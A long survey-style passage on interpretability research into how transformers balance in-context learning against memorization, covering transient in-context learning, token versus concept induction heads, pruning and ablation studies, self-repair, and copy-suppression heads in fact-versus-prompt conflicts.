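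While the attention head is weak, the MLP, which is the memorizing circuit, learns as if the head were absent. Once in-context learning has formed, the error left for the MLP to correct shrinks to about e^(−w) times its earlier size. With w = 5, this would slow memorization about 150-fold.

Nguyen and Reddy's networks began to learn in context at around 10,000 items, although their MLP could fit datasets of up to 50,000, so they still had capacity to memorize. The time needed to memorize K items grew as K^0.7, from which the theory predicted that the threshold would grow with prompt length N as N^1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41. A capacity limit in the MLP would not explain why the threshold depends on prompt length. The results don't rule out capacity limits in other networks, and Gibson and colleagues' two thresholds suggest that each account is right about a different transition.

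### In-context learning can fade

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues showed that a network can lose in-context learning after acquiring it. They trained 12-layer transformers to label handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each prompt had eight labeled examples, three of them from the same class as the character to be labeled. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could answer from the prompt or from memory. To test in-context learning alone, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the classes in each prompt.

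Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept improving. Most of these runs lasted 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study had stopped after 500,000, when in-context learning still looked permanent. Making the network deeper didn't prevent the decline. Adding more classes slowed it, as did making some classes moderately more common than others. Ordinary language has both features. But when a few classes were extremely common, in-context learning never appeared.

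With enough weight decay, in-context learning lasted until training ended, which fits the idea that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorizing thousands of labels. Varma and colleagues explained grokking similarly, by arguing that weight decay favors more efficient circuits. Applying weight decay to just the MLPs or just the layers that process the images reduced the fading, but applying it to just the attention layers did not.

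Nguyen and Reddy's model accounts for part of this. In their model, in-context learning fades only if weight decay shrinks the attention weights more than the MLP's. As the MLP slowly memorizes, less error is left to keep the attention weight w large, and weight decay eventually reduces w to zero. But Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning fade without weight decay, so there must be another cause. They suggested that attention can't match two drawings of the same character perfectly, which would give memorization a slightly lower training loss.

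### Rivals that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later tested this idea in a smaller network in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on 12,800 character classes, with two labeled examples in each prompt. They found that the network ended up with a hybrid strategy, which they called context-constrained in-weights learning. Its weights stored each character's label, but the network could output that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt.

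Swapping the labels of the two examples showed which strategy determined the network's answer. Suppose characters X and Y had labels 24 and 25 in training. The prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then asks about X. In-context learning gives 25 and the hybrid gives 24. Early in training the network usually gave the prompt's answer, then the two strategies were about evenly balanced, and finally the network gave the stored answer. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences. They would have given the same answers on ordinary training prompts throughout.

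Both strategies used the network's second layer, which copies a label from the prompt, but they competed for the first layer. During in-context learning, first-layer heads attended to the previous token, which let the second layer find the label next to the matching character. Later, these heads attended to their own position instead, which let the second layer select the label that the network had memorized for the character. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved the same as before at nearly every stage. When they froze the first layer, the behavior stopped changing.

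Sharing a layer also helped in-context learning to form. On data with labels reshuffled for every prompt, where only in-context learning works, a new network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had finished training on the ordinary data. That layer might have kept something from its original network's period of in-context learning, so another test used the second layer of a network trained only on data that the hybrid could solve. This layer helped if taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences, but not earlier or later. Once the hybrid had fully formed, even switching to data that allowed both did not make in-context learning appear.

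The researchers summarized the interaction in a toy model:

loss = (in-context error + μ) × (hybrid error) + α × (overlap in the first layer)

Both errors depend on the same second-layer parameters, so reducing one helps reduce the other. The last term penalizes having both first-layer mechanisms at once. If μ is above zero, only the hybrid can bring the loss to zero, so in-context learning forms first and then disappears. If μ is zero, whichever strategy forms faster should last.

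This suggested that making matching easier would preserve in-context learning. In the original data, the character in question and its match in the prompt were usually different drawings. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing for both, in-context learning lasted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network either. The successful prediction is good evidence for their explanation, at least on this kind of task.

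The fading of in-context learning differs from the result in Packard and McGaugh's rats, whose earlier strategy was still intact after a later one took control. In the transformer, training changed the first-layer heads that in-context learning needed, so disabling the later strategy would probably not bring the earlier one back.

### A Bayesian account

The circuits explain how a network changes strategy. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why these changes might be reasonable for a learner that prefers simple solutions. They model the network's prediction as a weighted average of two ideal predictors. The memorizing one assumes that every new sequence comes from a task seen in training, while the generalizing one allows for any task of the same kind. Bayes' rule sets the weights, and the logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing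 is

η = γ × N^(1−a) × (loss advantage of memorizing) − (extra complexity of memorizing)

Here N is the number of training steps, and γ and a describe how fast evidence builds up. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs and raising the compressed size to a fitted power. A memorizing predictor has to include every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

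Suppose a is 0.5, γ times the loss advantage is 0.1, and the extra complexity is 10. After 2,500 steps, η is −5 and memorizing has less than 1% of the weight. The two predictors have equal weight after 10,000 steps, and memorizing has more than 99% after 22,500. Doubling the extra complexity would delay the crossover to 40,000 steps. The theory therefore predicts that the time before memorizing takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and the networks showed this pattern.

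The theory also explains why training has opposite effects here and in modular addition. Varma and colleagues argue that both modular addition circuits can fit the training data equally well, so training eventually favors the more efficient one. Here the memorizing predictor fits the training data better, and with enough training that advantage outweighs its complexity.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on three tasks, fitting only three numbers for each set-up. It predicted the transformers' outputs very closely, explaining an average of 97% of the variation in a line-fitting task. They did not need to look inside the networks, so the fit doesn't show that a network contains two separate circuits. Their formula gives a single value of η for a given amount of training and number of tasks, so it doesn't explain why Nguyen and Reddy's networks split into two groups near the threshold.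 Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model only to sequences from the training tasks and left its extension to new tasks for later work.

### Which route controls conflict inputs?

In Singh and colleagues' swapped-label test, the strategy that dominated late in training also determined the network's answers when the prompt conflicted with stored knowledge. However, one network can follow the prompt on some inputs and stored knowledge on others. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models this with a gate that selects whichever of the two has the lower expected error for each input. The gate resembles the one in Erickson and Kruschke's model of how people use rules and exceptions.

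They tested the idea on transformers trained with five common classes, which made up 90% of the examples, and five rare ones. They then changed the labels so that the prompt contradicted memory. As the training set grew, in-context learning faded sooner for the common classes, because the network had enough examples to memorize them. For a time, the network answered from stored labels for common classes and from the prompt for rare ones. When they made the inputs noisier, and so harder to memorize, in-context learning did not fade.

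Language models trained on ordinary text show a similar shift. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) examined three BERT models at different points in training, using sentences such as "The happy is dog", where "happy", normally an adjective, is in a noun's position. As training went on, a probe on a middle layer increasingly classified such words by their usual part of speech rather than their position. When the researchers replaced the words with random vectors, which carry no stored information, the probe did well early in training but fell to chance by the end. Performance with random vectors declined similarly in Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts the next token. These are probe results, so they don't show which route controlled the models' output.

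Anand and colleagues also kept both routes in small models by repeatedly erasing the stored word vectors during the first part of training, then training normally. The models came to rely on memory for common words and on context for rare or new ones. Weight decay, which had preserved ordinary in-context learning in the 2023 experiments, did not preserve the ability to handle new words.

Later training can also change whether a model answers from stored knowledge or from the prompt. In a very small test, Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight facts about where people live, including that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then used prompts that said the person lived in an invented city, "Kjheergg", and asked for the city. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorized one.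 Even when it did not, fine-tuning had made the memorized answer more probable.

Ordinary fine-tuning may have a similar effect. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three datasets used to teach models to follow instructions and found that few examples required information from the user's text. Training on such examples could teach a model to give that text less weight. In work by Goyal and colleagues, described in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), fine-tuning a model on answers it already knew made it rely more on memory, while training on examples that contradicted its memory made it rely more on the prompt.

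The routes in language models may also be harder to separate than those in Gibson and colleagues' networks. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) identifies attention heads that contribute to both stored and contextual answers, and argues that standard training encourages them to form. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that heads favoring either stored knowledge or the prompt can switch to the other when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

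## Removing parts of a network to see whether mechanisms are separate

If two mechanisms use different parts of a network, a researcher should be able to disable either one and leave the other working. The clearest example in language models is copying text from the prompt. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) compares this copying to the dual-route account of reading aloud. A model can copy a word one token at a time, or carry over the word's meaning and then produce a word that fits.

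### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Token induction heads work like the induction heads in Gibson and colleagues' networks. If the prompt contains "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and "w" appears again later, they attend to the earlier "ax" and raise its score as the next token. Concept induction heads instead attend to the end of the earlier word, where models tend to store the whole word's meaning.

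To find the concept heads, Feucht and colleagues built prompts containing a string of random tokens, a name of several tokens, and then the same random string followed by the name's first token. In a corrupted version, they replaced everything before the repetition with other random tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They took each head's output at the position just before the name should reappear in the intact prompt and patched it into the corrupted one.

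concept copying score = average of [P(name's second token, with the head patched) − P(name's second token, corrupted prompt)]

A head that raises the probability of the second token from this position must carry information about more than the next token. To find the token heads, the researchers replaced the names with random tokens and measured the probability of the first token.

Few heads scored near the top on both measures, and the scores were not correlated. The division is not perfect, since the third-ranked token head in Llama-2-7b also attends noticeably to the ends of words.

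The researchers then disabled the top heads of one kind by replacing their activations with averages. In the tests, the model received a list of ten words and had to continue a second list that translated, copied or otherwise transformed them. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7b, with 1,024 prompts for each task.

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | fails | little or no effect |
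| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | little or no effect | accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | little or no effect | little or no effect |
| Capitalizing English words | little or no effect | little or no effect |

This double dissociation avoids several weaknesses of the patient studies. Feucht and colleagues chose the heads by their effects on names and random strings, before testing translation or synonyms. They compared two lesions of the same network and averaged over many prompts, so a few extreme cases can't explain the result. A difference in difficulty between the tasks can't explain it either, because each lesion spares the task the other damages. Either route can copy English words, so a researcher who tested only copying them would have concluded that neither group of heads mattered.

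The separation was weaker, but still distinct, when every word was a single token. Token heads can apparently help with translation in that case. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved much like Llama-2-7b. In Pythia-6.9b, removing concept heads again hurt performance much more on tasks that depend on meaning than on the other tasks, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion to more than 15 trillion for the others. This might explain why its results were less clear, but the models differ in other ways too.

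After 32 token heads were removed, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy. It turned "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" into "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form that kept its meaning. The patient G.R. made similar errors, such as reading "canary" as "parrot". The route through meaning doesn't determine the exact wording, so the token heads must have done so when the intact model copied word for word. The researchers chose 32 because removing that many heads produced paraphrasing without stopping copying altogether, so the examples show that paraphrasing can happen but don't measure how often.

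Feucht and colleagues used patching to test sufficiency. They took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt asking for the Italian translation of a Spanish word for "child" and put them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". When they patched another group, called function vector heads, the model kept the original word but changed the language. However, the two groups are not wholly distinct, because in both Llama models the same head had the highest concept score and the highest function vector score.

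### Two pruning studies

Feucht and colleagues first identified what individual heads did and then removed them. Other researchers start with a particular behavior and search for a set of heads to remove so that the remaining subnetwork behaves that way.

Ahuja and colleagues used this method on small transformers trained to form English questions. They attached a gate to each of a network's 48 attention heads, froze the network's weights and trained the gates. They penalized open gates so that the search would keep few heads, and by the end every gate was fully open or fully closed. They ran the search with three different goals on a network trained for 15,000 steps. The table shows how often each resulting subnetwork fronted the main verb's auxiliary on sentences where the two rules give different answers.

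| Goal of the pruning | Accuracy on the separating sentences |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 30% |
| Do well on the training data | 23% |
| Do well on 100 separating sentences | 100% |
| Do well on the training data and badly on the separating sentences | 0% |

The last subnetwork still answered every ordinary question correctly, so it behaved as the first-auxiliary rule predicts. Pruning could find a subnetwork of this kind from about step 6,000 of training. By about step 9,000, when the whole network scored only 5% on the separating sentences, pruning could also find a subnetwork that scored 100% on them. It could still find both kinds through most of the rest of training, even as the whole network's answers moved toward the English rule.

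Ahuja and colleagues also trained networks on the same 100,000 ambiguous examples plus 10,000 that fitted only the English rule. In these networks, pruning never found a subnetwork for the first-auxiliary rule, even with 128 combinations of settings. When the extra examples fitted only the first-auxiliary rule, pruning failed to find a subnetwork for the English rule. Apparently the networks never learned the unsupported rule, rather than learning it and later losing it.

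Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, reached a different conclusion about BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. They fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on the usual examples by checking whether the sentences share many words, but this shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

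Pruning the model 12 times from different random starting points produced 12 subnetworks. Each kept half of the model's parts and was chosen to reproduce the full model's predictions. All of them scored within about 3 percentage points of the full model on ordinary examples. One type of unfamiliar example tested whether the model wrongly infers "The actor ran" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran." On these, the subnetworks scored from 4.1% to 50.2%, and the full model scored 33.0%.

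Two of these subnetworks form a double dissociation by Shallice's standard. One scored 50.2% on the "if" sentences and 19.5% on sentences with subject and object swapped, while the other scored 18.0% and 41.4%. Yet the two shared many of their parts. Nine attention heads appeared in all 12 subnetworks in this group. Bhaskar and colleagues also made 12 smaller subnetworks by removing 70% of the parts. These relied almost entirely on the shortcut, and all 12 contained the same nine heads. If pruning had chosen heads at random, the expected number of heads common to all 12 smaller subnetworks would have been less than 0.0001.

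The same nine heads were in the subnetworks that pruning found just before the model began to generalize during fine-tuning. Four of them attend to words that appear in both sentences, as the shortcut would require. But removing these heads did not stop the model from using the shortcut.

| Heads removed from the full model | Ordinary examples | Swapped subject and object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
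| Head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three of the nine shared heads | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads a heuristic core. In their account, these heads compute simple features such as word overlap, and other heads use those features to detect when the shortcut would fail. The general route therefore depends on the shortcut's parts. However, removing some of the shared heads slightly improved performance on unfamiliar sentences. The main pattern also appeared in a second task, judging whether two questions meant the same thing, and in two other language models.

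### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in at least three ways that could explain their results.

| | Ahuja and colleagues | Bhaskar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning goal | produce a chosen behavior | reproduce the full model's predictions |
| Earlier training | none | large amounts of ordinary text |
| Task | choose which auxiliary to move | judge whether one sentence follows from another |

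The pruning goal affects which subnetwork a search finds. When Ahuja and colleagues searched their network using only the training data, they found a subnetwork that scored 23%, close to the whole network's 30%. They found subnetworks that scored 0% and 100% only when they searched for those extremes. Bhaskar and colleagues never searched for an extreme, so they could have missed a subnetwork that avoided the shortcut entirely.

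The conclusions also conflict less than they seem to. Ahuja and colleagues infer coexistence from the fact that different sets of heads give different answers, which can be true even if the sets overlap. Bhaskar and colleagues tested a stronger claim, that the competing subnetworks share no parts and that the network becomes simpler as one replaces the other. Merrill and colleagues had described grokking on sparse parity this way, with a sparse subnetwork replacing a dense one. But in BERT, the smallest subnetwork that could match the full model on unfamiliar sentences grew as the model began to generalize.

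BERT's subnetworks may share so much because of the task. Finding the main verb doesn't require knowing which auxiliary comes first, so the two question rules can be complete alternatives. But a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another needs to know which words they have in common even when it reasons correctly, so word overlap is a useful first step as well as a shortcut.

Pretraining could have contributed by producing heads that match repeated words. Five of the nine heads also appeared in every subnetwork for the question-matching task, so they may have matched repeated words before fine-tuning, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not test this. Applying Ahuja and colleagues' pruning goals to both the fine-tuned BERT model and an identical model trained on the task from scratch would separate the effects of the pruning goal from those of pretraining.

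### Pruning can create a behavior

Finding a subnetwork with a certain behavior does not prove that the whole network ever used the mechanism behind it, because choosing which parts to keep is itself a kind of training. The search is fitted to examples of the behavior it is meant to find, and with 48 gates there are about 280 trillion subnetworks to choose from. Pruning individual weights gives even more freedom. Bhaskar and colleagues cite work by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues showing that weight pruning can produce subnetworks that behave completely differently from the original network. Partly for this reason, Bhaskar and colleagues removed only whole heads and MLP layers.

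Ahuja and colleagues checked for this problem by pruning networks with random weights, and none of their three methods produced a subnetwork that followed either rule. But a trained network contains useful parts that a random one lacks, and removing some of them could produce a behavior that those parts had always canceled. Suppose one head adds 5 to the score of the main verb's auxiliary on every sentence and another subtracts 5, so that together they have no effect on the answer. Removing the second head would give a subnetwork that favors the English rule, even though that preference had never influenced the whole network's answers.

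The networks trained on unambiguous data are a better control. They had the same design and had learned about the same words and sentences, yet pruning could not extract the unsupported rule from them. This makes it unlikely that the method can assemble either rule from the parts of just any trained network. Ambiguous training may still produce the parts of both rules, while the whole network uses only one.

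The search for the English rule also used only separating sentences. A subnetwork that always moved the last auxiliary would score 100% on those but fail on "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait." A high score on the separating sentences therefore identifies the rule only if the subnetwork is also accurate on ordinary questions.

The result also depends on which parts are removed. Ahuja and colleagues trained some networks with only one attention head per layer, which left 64 possible subnetworks. On average, they found neither rule by pruning these networks, although the unpruned networks followed the English rule about 70% of the time. The networks may have had no separate rules, or different parts of the same head may have carried out different rules. Liu and Lu found a similar division within neurons using a frequency filter.

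### Memorized answers that depend on calculation

Memorization seems a good candidate for a separate mechanism, since a stored answer requires no calculation. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, tested this by training small transformers on data that included false answers, 5% of the total in the main experiments. One set of networks learned to add four-digit numbers. Another learned to answer two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen.

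The networks first learned to give the true answers even to falsely labeled problems, and only later memorized the false labels. (Liu and Lu saw the opposite order in modular addition, where networks fitted false labels slightly sooner than true ones.) The networks also kept calculating after they had memorized the false labels. When Du and colleagues applied the addition network's final output step to an earlier layer, they got the true first digit for about 50% of the falsely labeled problems and the false digit for about 10%. By the last layer, the network gave the false digit almost every time.

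This could mean that the networks calculated the true answer but did not use it. To test this, the researchers erased the intermediate answer from the two-step networks' activations. In the example, they removed the information that Adam's mentor was Drew. If a network had simply stored a false final answer for the whole question, removing Drew would not have affected that answer. But the erasure substantially reduced the probability of the memorized answers, and it reduced the probability of the calculated ones even more.

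Removing attention heads from the addition network gave a more complicated pattern. Removing two heads that read the leading digits of the numbers harmed calculated answers more than memorized ones. Removing two heads that read the second digits harmed memorized answers about as much but only slightly affected calculation. These results form a double dissociation, but the other experiments suggest that the mechanisms share most of their parts. Calculation depends heavily on the leading digits, while the memorized answers use information from all the digits.

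Du and colleagues could remove the memorized answers more cleanly because they had saved an earlier copy of the network. They ran the final network on the same problems but replaced the activations in its later MLP layers with those from step 1,000, before it had memorized anything. The network then lost most of the false answers but could still add. They traced the memorization partly to small changes in neurons that already helped with addition. One neuron normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, which is 7564, its activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after the network memorized the false answer 6108.

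Memorization therefore depends on calculation more than the reverse. It can disappear while calculation survives, but damaging the calculation also damages memorization. In BERT, by contrast, the more general behavior depends on the heads behind the shortcut. In both cases, the mechanism the network learned later builds on the one it learned first. Du and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so mechanisms can share parts in this way without pretraining.

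Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, argue for a clearer separation. They taught language models to associate each name with a color, then asked about the names in prompts that implied a different color. They compared nearly identical prompts, some that led a model to give the memorized color and others the inferred one, and found neurons whose activity differed between the two. Shifting the activity of these neurons in GPT-2 changed a memorized answer to an inferred one in 83.7% of cases. The reverse change succeeded in 35.8% of cases, and in another 30.4% the model gave neither answer.

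These experiments show that the neurons can influence which answer the network gives, but neurons that only help select the answer would have the same effect. The differences appeared mainly in later layers, which is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of answer share their early processing and separate near the output.

### Removing verbatim recall from language models

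Language models can also reproduce long passages of their training text word for word. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the parts of GPT-Neo-125m, a small language model, that do this. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model completed perfectly, then shortened the opening they gave it for each passage until it stopped following the original. They could then study the token that starts recall separately from the tokens that continue it.

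Lasy and colleagues found a circuit for starting recall that had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the model's total. When they corrupted this circuit in passages the model was already reciting, the model's accuracy on the next memorized token fell from 97% to about 13%. The circuits for continuing recall had much less effect on whether recall started. They conclude that the parts that start recall can also maintain it, but not the reverse.

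This conclusion depends heavily on the method. The researchers replaced activations with those from carefully matched passages, and the circuits performed poorly when they used zeros or averages instead. The contrast at the starting point was also sometimes very narrow, such as between ending a sentence with a period and continuing it with "who". A circuit that affects this choice might control sentence structure as well as memory. The circuits could stop recall in other kinds of text, including computer code and email, but were much worse at causing it. The researchers suggest that the circuits may stop recall simply by promoting some other token.

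Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed patterns of weights instead of heads or connections. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights change from their current values. The loss on a memorized passage is very sensitive to particular changes in the weights, but these changes differ from one passage to another, so the curvature for each change is low when averaged over a large amount of text. When the model uses a mechanism for many texts, the loss on all of them is sensitive to the same changes, so the average curvature is high.

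The researchers divided each chosen MLP weight matrix into components that link one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. They estimated the curvature of each component as

curvature = (average squared input along its input pattern) × (average squared loss gradient along its output pattern)

In one experiment, researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. Doing this in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B reduced exact recitation of memorized training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%, with less damage to other abilities.

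| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edit barely changed its recall of common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

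These results suggest a gradual range from widely shared mechanisms to very specialized ones. They are weaker evidence for two separate routes, because Merullo and colleagues did not find an opposite edit that removed reasoning and spared recitation. Perfect recitation is also an unusually fragile measure, because a model that gets each token right 93% of the time will complete a 50-token passage perfectly less than 3% of the time. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorized, even though only a small fraction of tokens differed. The cause was probably tiny numerical differences between computers.

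Merullo and colleagues' test on historical quotations is more convincing. The model had to produce only eight tokens, yet its success rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. If errors were independent, the model would be getting each token right about 80% of the time, a substantial loss.

The best evidence for a hidden general route comes from applying the same method to an image classifier. The classifier had been trained with false labels on 10% of its images, which made those images conflict inputs. Before the edit, it gave the false label to 81.6% of them and the true label to 10.5%. Afterward, it gave the false label to 3.5% and the true label to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edit did not use the true labels, so the network must already have learned most of what it needed to recognize these images.

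Eichin and colleagues followed memorization through the training of several Pythia models. They compared passages that appeared more than five times in the training data with rarer ones that the models had also memorized. Updates from the rest of the training data tended to erase the frequent passages, so the models needed to see them repeatedly. The rare passages were mostly unaffected. Much of the memorization happened early, before or while the models learned basic grammar, rather than after they had finished learning a general mechanism. The researchers could remove memorization from the final models by changing a small set of weights, mostly in the lower layers. However, each group contained only 32 passages, and the researchers estimated the influence of training by simulating updates at saved checkpoints.

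### Other parts compensate for a lesion

All these lesion experiments face the problem that the rest of the network responds to the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer during factual recall caused another to contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. If a head directly adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, but removing it lowers that logit by only 1.2, changes in other parts of the network have made up the remaining 0.8. For many heads in later layers, removal triggered this self-repair, but it did not fully restore the logit.

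Researchers were surprised that other components compensate for a removed head, because a model never loses a head in normal use and backup components therefore seem wasteful. Ahmad and colleagues give an explanation that doesn't require backups. In their account, later components normally oppose a signal, and this opposition eases when ablation removes the signal's source. In each of their four models, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the true-or-false verdict. Of 81 later components that wrote words related to truth or falsity, 52 opposed the signal from these neurons and 16 reinforced it.

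Their work also shows that ablation may distort a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for the matching false one, so a neutral value would be 5. Setting the activation to 0 moves it five times as far from neutral as the false statement does, so the rest of the network receives an exaggerated signal that the statement is false. Replacing the activation with its average over many statements is neutral overall, but it can still be far from neutral for a particular pair. Two researchers who report removing the same neuron may therefore have changed the network in quite different ways.

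Self-repair can make a part look unimportant when the network normally relies on it. It can also make one task look more resistant than another because the first has better backups. To find the backups, Gong and colleagues rank heads by a measure of growth:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact network

Gong and colleagues tested this on the GPT-2 heads that complete sentences about Mary and John. In 94% of comparisons between a known backup and another head, the backup showed more growth. The best method that used only the intact network ranked the backup higher in 67%. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage to the output, the ranking was no better than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. They also removed the main heads while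 holding the heads with the most growth at their original activations. Performance dropped sharply, which confirms that changes in those heads had been sustaining it.

A backup and a second route can both keep a task going after part of a network is removed, but a second route also contributes when the network is intact. Concept induction heads do contribute to translation in the intact network, because removing them alone damages it. The evidence is less direct for copying English words, which survives the loss of either group of heads. Two working routes would explain this, but other parts of the network could also be compensating. Removing both groups together would help distinguish these explanations, since copying should then fail if the model has no other way to do it.

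## Facts, context and arithmetic in pretrained language models

When a prompt states a true fact, copying it and remembering it give the same answer. A false statement can make the answers differ. Given the prompt "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", a model that copies will finish with "Indonesian", while one that relies on memory will finish with "English". Such a prompt is a conflict input if the model would have given the right answer without the false statement.

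Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built 62,992 prompts by pairing countries with the capitals of other countries. For example, one prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for Poland's capital. The language model Pythia-1.4b gave the remembered capital 43% of the time and the prompt's city 26% of the time. The remembered capital was a more common answer in larger models, and for countries that the training text mentioned frequently. The model also gave the prompt's city less often when it was a frequently mentioned one, such as Beijing.

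### How heads get credit for an answer

Yu and colleagues then looked for attention heads that favored one answer over the other. Their method, logit attribution, measures how much each head adds directly to a token's logit. The model has a list of numbers for every token it can produce. To get a head's contribution to a token, the researchers multiply the head's output by that token's list, number by number, and add up the products. A head's credit is the difference between its contributions to the two answers:

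credit toward London = (contribution to London's logit) − (contribution to Warsaw's logit)

Suppose each list has two numbers, rather than the hundreds or thousands in a real model. If a head's output is (2, −1), London's list is (1, 3) and Warsaw's is (2, 1), the head contributes 2×1 − 1×3 = −1 to London and 2×2 − 1×1 = 3 to Warsaw. Its credit toward London is −1 − 3 = −4, so it raises Warsaw's score relative to London's.

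A head that added nothing to Warsaw and took 4 away from London would also score −4, so you can't tell from the score alone whether a head recalls the fact or suppresses copying. The score also leaves out any effect the head has through later parts of the model.

Yu and colleagues picked two of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, one that favored the remembered capital and one that favored the city in the prompt. When they multiplied the first head's output by −0.7, the model gave the prompt's city 86% of the time and the remembered capital 4%. The negative multiplier reversed the head's contribution instead of removing it, so the result exaggerates how much the model normally depends on the head. Strengthening the same head raised the share of remembered capitals only from 43% to 50%.

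The head did not control memory in general. Its weights mostly promoted geographical words, and the same changes failed on a broader set of facts, where the model more often gave answers that matched neither the prompt nor its memory.

### Two heads that favor the fact

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used facts on a wider range of subjects. Each prompt stated a false fact and then repeated the sentence up to the answer, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The smallest version of GPT-2 copied the false answer on 96% of 10,000 prompts. The logits of the true and false answers began to separate after the fifth of the model's 12 layers, and attention heads contributed more to the gap than MLPs did.

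Two heads contributed about 70% of the total effect favoring the fact. Removing both cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When Ortu and colleagues instead multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, the share rose to about 50%. A similar change to three heads in the larger Pythia-6.9B raised its share of factual answers from 30% to about 50%.

The heads attended to "Google" rather than "iPhone", and they mainly lowered Google's logit and did little to raise Apple's. This suggests that they don't retrieve the fact or assess whether the prompt is reliable.

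McDougall, Conmy and colleagues had already worked out in *Copy Suppression* (2023) what one of the two GPT-2 heads does in ordinary text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it is already in the sentence. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. They call this copy suppression.

To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, the researchers removed everything it did except lower the logits of words that it attended to and that the model was already predicting. The restricted head kept 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions in a large collection of web text. The researchers did not choose the text to provoke copying, so the result is good evidence of what the head usually does.

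Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation that follows ablation. When GPT-2 processes the sentences about Mary and John, the two copy-suppression heads normally oppose the three main heads that copy the right name. Removing those three leaves the two heads little to oppose, which accounts for 39% of the compensation. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' account of self-repair. However, McDougall and colleagues also found backup heads that had not opposed the right name before the ablation and began to promote it only afterward.

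### The heads suppress true statements too

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the heads in Ortu and colleagues' experiment specifically counter false statements. They replaced the false answer in the prompt with the true one, as in "The official language of Australia is English. The official language of Australia is". Correct answers became steadily less common as they strengthened the heads, which suggests that the heads don't specifically counter false statements. At ten times the normal attention, both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B completed fewer than 70% of the sentences correctly. Pythia's wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

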